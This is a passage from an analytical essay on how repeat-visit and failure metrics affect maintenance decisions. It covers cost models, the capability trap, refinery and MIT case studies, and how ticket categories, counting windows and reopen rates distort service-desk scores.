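The formula treats the quality of each visit as fixed, so a defender of the metric could fairly object that it leaves out the metric's main purpose, which is to encourage better work. Suppose the score led mechanics to work more carefully, at no extra cost, and s rose from 12 to 18 months as a result. A maintainer who minimized visits would then visit every 18 months, and the true cost would be 3.3 a year, less than the original 4.0, so the penalty would have done more good than harm. But the interval would still be too long for the improved machine, because visiting every nine months would cut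 the cost to 2.7.

### Penalizing only failures

If the penalty applies only to failures, maintenance increases. With a charge of 5 per failure, the best interval between planned visits falls from six months to four, and failures drop by a third. The true cost rises to 4.3 because the third planned visit each year costs 1.0 and prevents failures that would cost only about 0.7. The maintainer may therefore do too much maintenance when the metric counts only failures, rather than too little, as happens when it also counts planned visits.

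Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a similar error caused by ownership. A contractor who owns a machine gains from any increase in its value, but may get only part of the benefit from what it produces. The contractor may therefore use the machine too cautiously or spend too much time caring for it. In the model, the remedy is to pay more for output, the opposite of the advice for an employee who uses the company's machine.

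However, a penalty on failures causes too much maintenance only if the maintainer already bears the full cost of a failure, and many do not. When a lift breaks down, the maintenance company pays for a mechanic's visit, while passengers may be stuck inside or have to climb the stairs. Suppose a failure costs 4 in total, of which the company bears only 1. Without a penalty, the company would service the lift every 12 months. A charge of 3 per failure would make it bear the full cost, and it would then service the lift every 6 months, which is the best interval.

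If the building's owner instead charged 3 for every visit, the company would pay 4 for a planned visit and 4 for a failure. It would keep the 12-month interval, so the charge would not improve maintenance. This supports leaving scheduled visits out of the score, as lift companies do when they count callbacks and North Carolina does when it counts telephone faults.

### When equipment does not wear out

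The calculation assumes that the machine wears out, the maintainer knows the costs, and each planned visit makes the machine as good as new. If any of these assumptions is false, a penalty on visits can have quite different effects.

The effect of a penalty on visits depends mostly on whether the equipment wears out. Some equipment is equally likely to fail at any age, so replacing an old part with a new one does not reduce the risk. Suppose a machine fails once a year on average, however recently a mechanic renewed it. Failures cost 4.0 a year on any schedule, and renewing the machine every six months adds 2.0. The cheapest policy is to stop these renewals, so a penalty on planned visits would discourage only wasted work. According to *Comparisons of policies based on relevation and replacement by a new one* (2026), whether minimal repair or renewal is better depends on how the equipment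 ages.

Airline data suggest that this is common. In 1978 Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap, two maintenance experts at United Airlines, published a study of how the risk of failure changed as aircraft components aged. Reliable's *The Six Failure Patterns* explains that 89 percent of the items had no age at which they began to wear out. The risk rose gradually for another 5 percent, and the remaining 6 percent showed pronounced wear. Nowlan and Heap concluded that an age limit could not improve the performance of the 89 percent.

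Later studies found broadly similar patterns. NASA's summary of the United Airlines work, a Swedish study and a US Navy study found that 8 to 23 percent of failures were related to age. *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*, a report by the submarine maintenance planning organization SUBMEPP, found no relationship between overhaul time and reliability in most cases.

These figures count types of component, so they do not show that 89 percent of maintenance is useless. A few types that wear out could account for much of the work. Reliable's *Rethinking Maintenance* argues that the 89 percent figure is misleading outside aviation, because trucks, rock crushers and slurry pumps work in very different conditions. NASA still recommends maintenance at fixed intervals where parts suffer abrasion, corrosion or metal fatigue.

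Some planned visits can also be useful when the risk of failure is constant. A mechanic may be able to hear that a bearing is about to fail even if its age doesn't help predict the failure. Inspecting the bearing can then prevent a breakdown, although replacing every bearing on a fixed date would not. A penalty on all visits would discourage the useful inspection as well as the pointless replacement.

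The formula also assumes that one failure does not cause others. *Renewal Hawkes Processes* (2025) extends the policy to systems where failures can cascade. As a rough illustration, suppose that each failure in the original example causes 0.25 more failures on average. The cost of each original failure rises from 4 to 5, and the best interval shortens from 6 months to about 5.4. Skipping maintenance therefore costs more in such a system than in the original example.

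### When maintenance causes faults

Nakagawa considers planned maintenance that sometimes leaves a machine no better than before, for example because of wrong adjustments or bad parts. In the original example, if one planned visit in ten has no effect, the best interval shortens from 6 to about 5.4 months, because the maintainer has to visit more often to make up for the ineffective visits.

If visits cause new faults, however, a modest penalty on planned visits could bring the schedule closer to the best one. Suppose one planned visit in four causes a failure soon afterward. The expected cost of each planned visit rises from 1 to 2, and the best interval lengthens to about 8.5 months. A company that kept to six months would pay 6.0 a year instead of 5.7.

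Evidence from aviation suggests that maintenance can do this kind of damage. During the Second World War, the biologist C. H. Waddington and his colleagues studied about 40 British B-24 bombers that hunted submarines. Unscheduled repairs rose sharply after each 50-hour maintenance session and then declined until the next one, according to AOPA's *Quantifying maintenance risk*. Waddington concluded that "inspection tends to increase breakdowns" (quoted in Ignizio, *The Waddington Effect*). After the air force lengthened the intervals and reduced scheduled maintenance, effective flying hours across the bomber fleet rose by more than 60 percent. Some of this gain may have come from spending less time in the workshop, so it does not measure how many faults the inspections had caused.

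Scarpazza and Hutter (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Accidents and Serious Incidents Due to Maintenance*, looked for the same pattern in small private aircraft, using US accident records from 2008 to 2024. These records omit uneventful flights, so the researchers could not directly calculate accidents per hour flown at each point after an inspection. Instead, they compared accidents caused only by the aircraft with accidents caused only by people, assuming that recent maintenance does not affect human error.

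By this measure, the risk from the aircraft was 33.8 percent above the baseline in the first hour after an inspection. It fell to the baseline after 31 hours and reached its lowest point, 43.6 percent below the baseline, at 188 hours. It then rose, crossing the baseline again at 327 hours. The early risk may come from mechanics' mistakes or from new parts that fail early, and the later rise is consistent with wear.

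Mike Busch, who wrote the AOPA column and sells maintenance services to aircraft owners, suggests that inspections every 300 hours or 24 months might be safer than the current 100 hours or 12 months. The accident data give some support to a longer interval but are not a test of one. Few of these aircraft fly 200 hours between inspections, and those that do may differ from the rest in other ways. Inspections may also have found cracks or leaks that would have caused accidents later, and the records cannot include those prevented accidents.

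Aircraft manufacturers have a more direct way to decide when fewer visits are safe. According to AIN (2026), Textron Aviation lengthened one maintenance interval from 12 months on an earlier business jet to 18 months on its successor, and expects the change to reduce scheduled maintenance events by a third. It based the change on records from the existing fleet and on improvements to the aircraft's design. Bombardier adjusts its intervals in both directions, shortening them when components fail early. A penalty on visits can also lead to an interval of 18 months instead of 12, whether or not the aircraft can go that long between visits.

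## The delay between skipped maintenance and failure

A company that stretches a maintenance interval too far usually doesn't find out for some time. In the meantime, it saves the cost of the skipped visits, and the machine runs for more hours. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, call this delay the "grace period". It is central to their explanation of why organizations neglect maintenance even when the neglect costs more than it saves.

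### The capability trap

Their theory starts from a simple equation:

output = hours spent working × capability

Capability is the amount that an hour of work produces, which depends on the state of the machines, the skills of the staff and the quality of the procedures. Repenning and Sterman treat it as a stock, meaning a quantity that builds up or runs down over time, like water in a tank. Maintenance, training and improvements add to the stock after a delay. It also decays, because machines wear out and procedures become outdated. The capability trap is the following sequence:

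1. Managers want more output than they are getting, so they put pressure on the staff.
2. Once the staff have no spare hours left, they take time from maintenance and improvement.
3. Output rises at once, because people spend more hours on production and machines no longer stop for servicing.
4. Capability slowly declines.
5. Breakdowns increase and output falls short again, so managers increase the pressure.

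Two feedback loops drive this sequence. In the shortcuts loop, skipping maintenance quickly closes the gap between actual and desired output, which eases the pressure. The reinvestment loop works through changes in capability, which can take months or years. Less maintenance reduces output per hour, which leaves even less time for maintenance. This loop can also help the organization, since mechanics with fewer breakdowns to repair have more time to prevent the next ones.

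In an invented example, a team spends 32 hours a week on production and 8 on maintenance, which is just enough to keep capability steady at 100 units an hour, so it makes 3,200 units a week. If the team moves 6 of the maintenance hours to production, weekly output jumps to 3,800. If capability then falls by 2 percent a month, weekly output stays above 3,200 for nine months, and total output since the cut stays ahead of the old schedule for 18 months. A manager who changes jobs every year and a half would therefore leave with a good record each time.

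After two years the team makes only about 2,340 units a week. Going back to 8 hours of maintenance would at first reduce output to about 1,970, because capability takes time to rebuild. Repenning and Sterman call this pattern "worse before better", and they argue that many managers abandon improvement programs during the initial drop.

### Why managers misread the early gain

Managers see output rise after they apply pressure, but not everything the staff did to raise it. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a manager needs six more hours of production from each worker every week. Each worker finds two hours by taking shorter breaks and the other four by skipping maintenance, training and improvement work. The manager sees the full gain and concludes that each worker had been wasting six hours a week, when the true figure was two.

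By the time capability declines, the decision that caused it is months old, but the manager can see the operator producing faulty parts. Pressure also seemed to work last time. The manager therefore blames the workers and pushes them harder, which Repenning and Sterman call a self-confirming attribution error. Workers can unintentionally reinforce the mistake by hiding skipped maintenance, which looks like proof that they were unreliable all along if the manager finds out.

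In *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, Repenning and Sterman (2002) developed this account from two improvement programs in one division of a US carmaker. They held 64 interviews with 56 people. One program greatly shortened manufacturing times, but the other, meant to speed up product development, mostly failed. Managers blamed undisciplined engineers, and one described a "Wild West culture". Engineers said they had never had time to learn the new tools.

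The interviews show that the two groups explained the failure differently, but not which group was right. Both programs had finished before the interviews, so hindsight may also have affected people's memories. The researchers tried to limit this problem by checking the accounts against company records.

Preventive work also gets little credit, a problem that an engineer at a car company summed up in the words that became the title of the 2001 paper. People notice a breakdown and can thank the mechanic who repairs it, but they don't see the breakdowns that maintenance prevents. If a mechanic replaces 100 worn belts and 30 of them would have broken within a year, nobody can identify those 30.

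This delay can affect who gets promoted. A project leader told Repenning and Sterman that his company's culture "rewards the heroes" and that he had risen by rescuing troubled programs. They argue that such managers tend to promote people like themselves, so an organization can come to judge good work by how people handle emergencies.

### Du Pont and the refineries

In 1991 the chemicals company Du Pont compared its maintenance with that of the best firms in its industry. It spent 10 to 30 percent more than they did on maintenance per dollar of plant value, yet its plants ran 10 to 15 percent less of the time. A team led by Winston Ledet, an experienced manager, built a computer simulation to find out why.

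*The Manufacturing Game*, a paper about the Du Pont model, treats the time between failures as a result of management decisions, whereas the formula in the previous section took the machine's rate of wear as given. In the simulation, cutting planned maintenance leads to more breakdowns. Repairs take up the mechanics' time, and production managers become less willing to shut down running machines for service.

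*From Continuous Improvement to Centralized Information*, by Jay and Roth, draws on *Playing the Maintenance Game*, by Carroll, Sterman and Marcus, and reports that diagrams and demonstrations of the model failed to interest plant staff, so the team turned it into a board game. Players who cut planned maintenance keep costs low for a while, but then their machines start to fail. If they increase it instead, costs rise at first and fall later. About 1,200 people had taken part in the workshops by the end of 1992.

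Repenning and Sterman report that at Du Pont plants that had adopted the program by the end of 1993, the average time between pump failures rose by 12 percent each time a plant's total operating experience doubled. At 23 similar plants without the program, it rose by 5 percent per doubling. Direct maintenance costs fell by 20 percent at the plants with the program and rose by 7 percent at the others.

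This comparison is better evidence than a before-and-after figure, but the participating plants were not a random sample, and their managers may already have been keener on maintenance. The company-wide saving of more than $350 million a year is an estimate.

BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the game in 1994, after years of cost cutting. Maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months, but the managers had seen this happen in the game and kept going. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58, and the number of failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998.

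Repenning and Sterman took these figures from conference papers and correspondence by BP staff. The failure count starts three years earlier than the program, so some of the fall may have come before the program began. The financial claims are harder to assess. BP staff put the benefits at $43 million a year and the cost at $320,000. They gave the ratio as 143 to 1, but those figures give about 134 to 1. BP announced in 1996 that it would close the refinery. Some employees left, and those who stayed had an unusually strong reason to improve it. Another company bought the refinery in 1998.

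One small project at Lima supports the idea that managers had neglected improvements that would have paid for themselves. A team took two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery from burning off surplus butane, for a reported saving of $1.5 million a year. The team's members had known about the problem and its solution for eight years.

Jay and Roth studied the same program at another US refinery, which they call Redberg. Failures of pumps, motors and other rotating equipment fell by about a third, from 995 in 2001 to 674 in 2004. But these records begin two years after the first workshops. Older records show that downtime peaked around 1996 and was already falling when the program started in 1999. The refinery was also going through an $850 million expansion.

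The program may well have helped Redberg, but these data cannot show by how much. Roth was a consultant to the refinery while the program was running, so he had no obvious reason to understate its success.

### Deferred maintenance at MIT

Universities also neglect maintenance, so pressure for quick profits cannot fully explain the problem. Lyneis and Sterman (2015), in *How to Save a Leaky Ship*, studied the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Sterman works. MIT has a large endowment, can borrow cheaply and has no shareholders. Yet between 2005 and 2007 its maintenance staff spent more than 85 percent of their hours responding to breakdowns and complaints. About 40 percent of hours went to urgent problems, compared with a recommended 10 percent or less.

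In 2007 an engineering firm found more than $1.4 billion of deferred maintenance on the campus. That total includes the cost of bringing old buildings up to current standards, which even well-maintained buildings can fail to meet, so it measures more than the damage from skipped maintenance.

Lyneis and Sterman also used work records to test whether mechanics cut corners under pressure. They estimated that a 10 percent increase in workload relative to available hours led mechanics to finish each job about 1.3 percent faster. The printed statistics are inconsistent about how strong this evidence is, but chance is an unlikely explanation either way. Faster work isn't necessarily worse, but a mechanic told the researchers that staff "tweak something until no one is complaining" and then leave.

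Lyneis and Sterman's *Green, Simple, and Profitable*, an earlier version of the study that does not name the university, shows one effect of neglect by comparing two buildings over 21 days. The building with new steam traps, which drain water from heating pipes, used more steam on cold days and less on mild ones, while the building with old traps used steam at a constant rate whatever the weather. MIT also reported that $150,000 of overdue work on its biology building cut energy costs by about $360,000 a year. These results come from only a few buildings.

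The long-term results come from a simulation that runs to 2030. If MIT had kept its old policies, the backlog would have grown to 5.6 times its 2005 level. An extra $5 million a year for maintenance between 2010 and 2015 raised the share of preventive work from about 8 percent to nearly 30 percent, but only while the money lasted. The buildings were still decaying faster than MIT was renewing them. Sustained spending of $150 million a year on renewal gradually reversed the decline.

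Extra preventive maintenance did not always pay for itself, even in this model. When Lyneis and Sterman added the same five-year maintenance increase to the renewal program, the combination came out $2.9 million worse than renewal alone. The model leaves out some benefits, such as safety and comfort, so the true result could be better.

### A 30-day score while a machine decays

An MIT supervisor explained why repairs to small defects get put off: "the customer doesn't care if a belt is flapping in a fan". The fan might run for another year and then stop one night in January. The timeline below follows an imaginary fan like this. The score counts every visit within 30 days of the previous one, planned or not.

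| Time | Maintenance | State of the fan | Repeats scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–3 | A mechanic checks and tightens the belt every four weeks | Runs well | 3 |
| Months 4–6 | The manager cancels the checks | Runs well, but the belt loosens | 0 |
| Months 7–14 | None | Still runs, but the loose belt wears down its pulley | 0 |
| Month 15, first week | A mechanic fits a new belt | Stops when the old belt breaks | 0 |
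| Month 15, third week | A second mechanic replaces the belt and the pulley | Stops again when the worn pulley ruins the new belt | 1 |

The score stays perfect for the eleven months the fan is deteriorating. Even the breakdown in month 15 does not count as a repeat, because the last visit was almost a year earlier. The first repeat comes two weeks later, and it counts against the mechanic who fitted the new belt, even though it was the manager who canceled the checks.

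Exempting planned visits would remove the reward for canceling them. The score would then be zero for the first 14 months, so it would not encourage the neglect, but it would not give any warning either.

A longer counting window would detect more of the decay. Without a planned visit, the machine in the previous section would fail once on average in 12 months. Less than 1 percent of that year's expected failures come in the first month, and a quarter come in the first six months. But a six-month window also picks up more returns unrelated to the earlier job. Short windows are better at detecting botched repairs, which often fail quickly, than at detecting wear.

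### How far the evidence goes

Repenning and Sterman base their theory on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from telecommunications to oil, and say they saw the pattern in almost every organization they studied. But the choice of cases makes it hard to know how common the trap is. The carmaker study deliberately selected "dramatic successes or failures". *Designing sustainability programs to avoid and escape the capability trap* describes earlier research as focused on systems that had fallen into the trap or escaped it. A company that cut maintenance and suffered no harm would probably not appear in these studies.

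*The Capability Trap*, a conference paper, applies the theory to public transport, foster care, prisons and health care, but does not claim "definitive evidence" for any of them. The case studies are therefore good evidence that the trap can happen, but much weaker evidence of how often it does.

Firms that sacrifice long-term investment to meet earnings targets are often rewarded for it, according to a significant body of research noted in the published version of *Making the Numbers*. An earlier version (Repenning and Henderson, 2010) offers an explanation based on a model with a tipping point. In the model, a firm whose capability is well above this point can make short-term cuts with little lasting harm, but the same cuts can send a weaker firm into accelerating decline.

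The model concerns company earnings, and a maintenance manager cannot use it to find the tipping point. But if the idea also applies to maintenance, one harmless cut is poor evidence that the next will be harmless, because the first may have used up part of the margin.

### When cutting maintenance is right

Some maintenance is wasted. At Redberg, a seal on one pump kept failing, so a team formed after a game workshop looked into it. An engineer asked why the refinery ran the pump at all, and it turned out nobody needed it. The refinery shut the system down, which ended the seal repairs.

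Operators at the Redberg refinery used to alternate between two large gas compressors each month so that mechanics could service the idle one. The refinery later stopped alternating them, and a maintenance worker told Jay and Roth that one compressor had not run for more than three years. If the other failed, the refinery would have to burn off the gas. The worker saw the change as reckless cost cutting. Whether it was depends on how often the remaining compressor fails and how much an outage costs, and Jay and Roth don't give either figure.

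Airlines found unnecessary maintenance on a much larger scale. Nowlan and Heap's 1978 study helped establish reliability-centered maintenance, which keeps a scheduled task only if it is effective against a particular failure and worth its cost. Most of the aircraft parts in their study did not wear out with age, so many scheduled overhauls brought no benefit. Dropping those overhauls gives an airline the immediate gain of the capability trap without the later decline.

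In the first few months, a manager who has cut useless work and one who has cut essential work may see the same figures. Costs fall, machines run for longer and breakdowns do not increase. Lyneis and Sterman recommend tracking the backlog of deferred maintenance and the rate of defects, which can reveal decay before machines fail. A manager can also stop the checks on half of a group of similar machines and compare the two halves. The comparison has to run for longer than the parts normally take to wear out. A six-month trial on the imaginary fan would have shown no harm from canceling its checks.

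## How the definition of a repeat shapes behavior at service desks

When a neglected fan or server stops working, someone reports it to a service desk, where staff choose a category for the report. The category can determine whether the job counts as a repeat.

Many desks take their categories from ITIL, a widely used set of guidelines for running IT services. The software company BMC lists several of them. An incident is an unplanned interruption to a service or a drop in its quality. A problem is a cause, or possible cause, of one or more incidents. A change adds, alters or removes something that could affect a service. UNC's *ServiceNow Dictionary*, a university glossary, also defines a service request as a user's request for something such as information, advice or a standard change.

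Staff can log the same call as an incident or as a service request, according to AXELOS's *ITIL 4 Foundation Glossary* (2020). The table shows four ways to record work on a disk that keeps filling with logs.

| Category | What staff record | Effect on a count of repeat incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | The program has stopped because the disk is full | Each incident after the first adds a repeat |
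| Service request | The program's owner asks for more storage | None |
| Problem | The program writes too many logs | Depends on whether incidents linked to the problem still count |
| Change | An engineer sets the computer to archive old logs | None |

The categories often reflect real differences. An owner who asks for storage before the disk fills is doing preventive maintenance, so it makes sense to leave that request out of the count. But a technician can record an outage as a request for storage, which improves the score without preventing any failures. A desk can stop this relabelling by counting every ticket, but then a team that asks for storage each month will have a worse record than one that waits for a crash every quarter.

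Staff can also miss repeats by never looking for a common cause. *Breaking the Cycle of Recurring Failures* (2024) describes this pattern in older banking systems. It gives nine example incidents, each with its own ticket number, that share only four underlying issues. Three were cases of storage running out, and two were failed backups. If the desk matched tickets by issue, five of the nine would be repeats.

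### Closing, reopening and merging tickets

A repeat can occur only after someone has closed the first ticket. Under the US communications regulator's definitions for telephone companies (FCC, 2007), a second call about an unresolved fault is a "subsequent" report, not a repeat. A company can therefore reduce its repeats by keeping reports open for longer, but this increases its average repair time, which it also has to report. The company can also resolve a report by recording that it found no trouble.

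The reopen rate can also depend on who may close a ticket. Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues studied bug reports for Microsoft Windows in *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Reopened* (2012). The person who reported a bug usually had to approve the fix before the report closed, which should reveal some failed repairs while the ticket is still open. A desk where technicians close their own tickets could have a higher reopen rate even if its repairs were just as good.

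When a fault comes back, staff can reopen the old ticket or start a new one. At Mozilla, which makes Firefox, a bug keeps the same number however often it reopens, according to *Debt-Prone Bugs* (2017). One Microsoft employee in the Windows study preferred to open a new ticket whenever a problem outlasted its fix, because repeated fixes under one number were hard to follow. That is reasonable, but a team that adopted this rule would have a reopen rate of zero however bad its repairs.

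Merging tickets can make the score more accurate or less so. If ten people report the same outage, merging their reports keeps the nine extra ones from counting as repeats. But merging this month's outage with last month's would hide a real repeat. Other Microsoft employees described tickets that covered several small defects and were reopened as each one was found, even if every repair had worked.

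*Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) treats frequent reopening as a warning sign but counts several status changes within five minutes as one. Reopening a ticket immediately after closing it by mistake therefore does not count as an extra change.

### What makes two problems the same

Suppose a server crashes on Monday because a program used up its memory, and again on Thursday because a disk failed. The second crash is a repeat if the desk matches tickets by asset or by symptom, but not if it matches them by cause. If the same program then crashes a different server, a desk that matches by asset won't count that crash as a repeat.

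*Mining Root Cause Knowledge from Cloud Service Incident Investigations for AIOps* (Saha and Hoi, 2022) used a stricter rule for about 2,000 investigations at the software company Salesforce. It counted an incident as a repeat if its symptom, cause and resolution all resembled those of an earlier one, measured by how many words the records shared. The count therefore depends partly on how engineers word their records, and it can miss a recurring fault that a second engineer repairs in a different way.

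Repeats appeared throughout the period and took about as long to resolve as new incidents. Saha and Hoi blame this largely on the lack of a system for reusing what engineers had learned. In the process they describe, engineers may first restart a computer that is running out of memory and look for the cause later. If the desk closes the ticket after the restart, a later crash counts as a repeat, even when restarting was the right first step.

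Any rule based on similarity also needs a cutoff. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) scored how closely each incident matched the most relevant earlier one. Of the incidents, 18.8 percent scored above 0.8 and 10.7 percent scored below 0.2. A manager who set the cutoff at 0.8 would report that 18.8 percent of incidents were repeats, and lowering it to 0.2 would raise that figure to 89.3 percent.

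### One hundred jobs and two windows

The length of the counting window has a similar effect. In the invented example below, a repair firm completes 100 jobs, and 25 of the machines need exactly one more visit within 30 days.

| Reason for the next visit | Days 1–7 | Days 8–30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repair failed | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| A new, unrelated fault | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| A planned service | 2 | 6 | 8 |
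| All visits | 11 | 14 | 25 |

The firm's success rate for the same work depends on how a repeat is defined. If every visit to the same machine counts as a repeat, 89 percent of jobs succeed under a 7-day window and 75 percent under a 30-day window. If only failed repairs count, the figures are 92 and 88 percent.

Extending the window from 7 to 30 days adds four failed repairs to the count, but it also adds ten visits unrelated to the quality of the repair. The share of returns that are failed repairs drops from 73 percent to 48 percent.

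The longer window also gives the firm more reason to delay maintenance. Under the 7-day rule, the firm could raise its score from 89 to 91 percent by delaying two services for a few days, which would probably do little harm. Under the 30-day rule, it could raise its score from 75 to 83 percent by delaying all eight services past the end of the month. Exempting planned services would produce the same 91 and 83 percent without any delay.

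In a year of incidents at a Microsoft email service, 93.8 percent of recurring incidents reappeared within 20 days, according to *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023). A 30-day repeat window would have caught nearly all of them. But this is only one computer service, and a worn bearing may take much longer to fail.

Field Service News' *What First Time Fix Rate Can't Tell You About Service Performance* recommends that repair firms use a window of at least 30 days. The article uses data from more than 6 million work orders that Aquant, a software vendor, analyzed in 2022. The first-time-fix rate fell as the window lengthened, and the article suggests that firms with a large gap between their 7-day and 30-day rates are focusing on their numbers rather than their customers. But a longer window can only add returns, so some decline is inevitable,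 and the imaginary firm above has a 14-point gap without any manipulation.

### First-time fix in field service

A technician can also fail to finish on the first visit for reasons unrelated to skill. Suppose she correctly finds that a dishwasher needs a new pump, but she has no pump in her van and must return with one. The job counts as a failed first visit. The technician sees the second visit as necessary, but the company may see it as a repeat failure, because someone could have asked the customer for the model number and put a pump in the van.

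Some repairs need two stages even when every part is available. A plumber may have to stop a leak and let the wall dry before plastering it. Without an exemption like Scotland's for jobs planned over several visits, the plumber has a reason to plaster over a damp wall. The technician with no pump likewise has a reason to replace the whole dishwasher. These are predictions from the scoring rule, and how often either happens is an open question.

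Field Service News reports that a failed first visit leads to an average of 2.5 more visits, so companies have good reason to want fewer failed first visits. But the article does not separate failures caused by missing parts from those caused by poor diagnosis. It gives a first-time-fix rate of about 75 percent both overall and for the best fifth of the workforce, and 59 percent for the worst fifth. These figures are consistent only if the technicians in between did better than the best fifth or if the article combined different measures.

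A firm also has to decide how to count planned visits. If technicians finish 80 of 100 repairs on the first visit, the first-visit completion rate is 80 percent. If the firm adds 100 routine services to the total and technicians complete all of them in one visit, the rate rises to 90 percent (180 of 200). Counting planned visits as jobs therefore rewards a firm for scheduling more of them, including pointless ones, while counting them as returns discourages even useful ones. Leaving them out of both counts avoids both effects.

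### Repeat reports on telephone lines

The FCC defines a repeat as a customer's report of trouble on the same line within 30 days after the company resolves an initial report. It collected figures on repeats to monitor service quality.

The Illinois Administrative Code's *Trouble Reports* limits repeats to 20 percent of all customers' trouble reports in a month, excluding faults in customers' own equipment, wiring inside the building and emergencies. Virginia's *20 Va. Admin. Code § 5-428-90* sets a limit of 16 percent. The North Carolina Administrative Code instead compares repeats with the number of telephone lines, a difference that can change the reward for maintenance.

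Suppose a company with 10,000 lines receives 400 initial reports and 100 repeats in a month. Repeats are 20 percent of all reports, which just meets the Illinois limit. The company then replaces its worst cables, and monthly reports fall to 200 initial ones and 80 repeats. Customers now make 220 fewer reports, but the repeat share has risen to 29 percent and the company is over the limit. By North Carolina's measure, the company has improved from 1.0 to 0.8 repeats per 100 lines. Illinois also limits total reports per line, which gives the company a separate reason to replace the cables.

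The Illinois rule on trouble reports does not itself set a fine. California's regulator, the CPUC, took a tougher approach in its proposed *Decision Adopting General Order 133-D* (2016), which included automatic fines of up to $25,000 a day for missing any of three standards. One standard covers all customer trouble reports, so a repeat is penalized no more than a first report. That standard, which took effect in 2017, allows six to ten reports per 100 lines, according to the CPUC's *General Order 133-D*.

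ETI's *ILEC Responses to Service Outages* (2019) analyzed about eight million trouble reports from AT&T and Frontier, two telephone companies in California. The companies attributed most outages to weather damage and other failures in equipment outside their exchanges, and outages were strongly related to rainfall. A company's score could therefore improve in a dry year without extra maintenance. The reports run from 2010 to 2017 and cover only the first year of the new standard, which is too little to show whether fines changed how the companies maintained their networks.

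### Why software bugs reopen

Researchers have studied reopened software bugs in more detail. *Revisiting reopened bugs in open source software systems* (Tagra, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined 47 large Apache Software Foundation projects. Of the 188,629 bugs, developers had reopened 9,993, or 5.3 percent. The researchers then read the comments on a random sample of 370 reopened bugs to find out why they had been reopened.

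| Reason for reopening | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The fix did not work or caused trouble when developers added it to the program | 202 | 54.6% |
| Someone needed to correct the record | 90 | 24.3% |
| The first assessment was wrong | 52 | 14.1% |
| No stated reason | 26 | 7.0% |

If the sample is representative, about 2.9 percent of all bugs were reopened because of technical failures, a little over half the headline rate. The researchers classified the bugs independently and agreed closely, so the split is probably fairly reliable for these projects.

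Almost a quarter of the reopenings involved no repair. Developers had to reopen a bug to change certain fields, such as the software version that contained the fix. They typically closed it again the same day. A target for the reopen rate would therefore discourage them from correcting records. Tagra and colleagues recommend letting developers edit these fields without reopening the bug.

The wrong assessments included 14 bugs that developers had closed because they couldn't reproduce them and 10 that they had mistaken for duplicates. *Anvaya* (2015), which sorted bugs into six groups, found that in five of the groups developers reopened bugs they had decided not to fix. In cases like these, reopening a ticket shows that someone closed it without a repair, so a reopen rate can reveal needed work that a developer had dismissed.

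The 358 Microsoft employees who answered Zimmermann and colleagues' survey gave similar reasons. The largest group of answers concerned bugs that were hard to reproduce. Some bugs had several causes, such as multiple memory leaks that developers could find only one at a time. Testers also reopened bugs because the fix had not yet reached the version they were testing, which one respondent said "happens all the time".

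The reopen rate also depended on who or what found the bug. In Windows Vista, bugs that customers found were 1.33 times as likely to reopen as the average bug, while those that code-checking software found were about half as likely. A developer who handles customers' reports could therefore look worse than an equally skilled colleague who handles other bugs. Bugs from first-time reporters reopened relatively rarely, perhaps because these people lacked the confidence to argue when a developer closed their report. If so, a low rate can partly reflect customers giving up.

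### Penalties, bonuses and repeat calls

None of these bug studies tested what happens when a reopened ticket costs someone money. Hathaway, Kagan and Dada came closest in *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma*. They modeled call-center workers who can try to solve a customer's request or transfer it to an expert, then tested some of the model's predictions on people. When transfers carried a financial penalty, participants made disproportionately few of them. The penalty applied to transfers rather than repeat calls, but if technicians respond the same way to a charge for return visits, they may cut useful visits by more than the calculation for the ideal maintainer suggests.

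Field evidence on bonuses is mixed. In *Making the right call*, Clemens and Sauermann (2025) studied a Dutch telephone company that introduced quarterly bonuses of up to 12 percent of wages, based only on customers' ratings. The bonus did not improve ratings on average. It helped highly skilled agents do better, while less skilled agents spent longer on each call without raising their ratings. But the bonus did not depend on repeat calls, and the study did not cover maintenance work.

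There is better evidence that repeat calls reflect the quality of service. Orellana, Magga and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating causal effects of customer satisfaction on downstream metrics*, analyzed 214,013 calls to LATAM Airlines, mostly about ticket changes. Another call followed within 24 hours of 80,060 of them (37 percent). The researchers matched calls by customer or "family", a group linked by shared phone numbers, because people often call back from a different phone. They did not match calls by issue.

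Among callers who answered a survey, 40 percent of those who said their issue was unresolved called again, compared with 18 percent of those who said it was resolved. This gap of 22 percentage points may misstate the effect of resolving an issue, because customers who are harder to please may be more likely both to complain and to call back. To account for this, Orellana and colleagues compared calls that happened to reach agents with better or worse records, since calls go to whichever agent is free. They estimated that resolving an issue cuts repeat calls by 66 percentage points.

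This estimate is larger than the 40 percent of unresolved callers who called back, so it cannot apply to the average unresolved caller. Better agents may also prevent repeat calls in ways the survey question does not capture. Both estimates still point in the same direction. Nearly half of the surveyed repeat callers had said their issue was resolved, which suggests that many either had a new question or later found that the answer had not worked.

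The claim that repeat-based metrics make service desks do less maintenance rests on practitioners' reports and reasoning about incentives. None of these studies measured maintenance before and after a desk introduced such a metric. In *Repeat calls versus first-contact resolution*, the consultant Eyl reports that some utilities wanted to link pay to solving problems on the first call, a measure Eyl found hard to define. In a 2014 poll of 148 people, which Jones describes in *A Repeat Call is Most Likely to be Caused by an Agent*, 61 percent blamed agents for repeat calls and 54 percent blamed process failures. Respondents could choose both, and the poll recorded opinions rather than actual causes.

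### When speed is also rewarded

Defenders of reopen rates can argue that desks often reward speed, so technicians would close tickets too hastily if reopened tickets didn't count against them. *Threshold Routing to Trade Off Waiting and Call Resolution in Call Centers* describes a natural trade-off between answering calls quickly and resolving them, with callbacks as a common measure of resolution.

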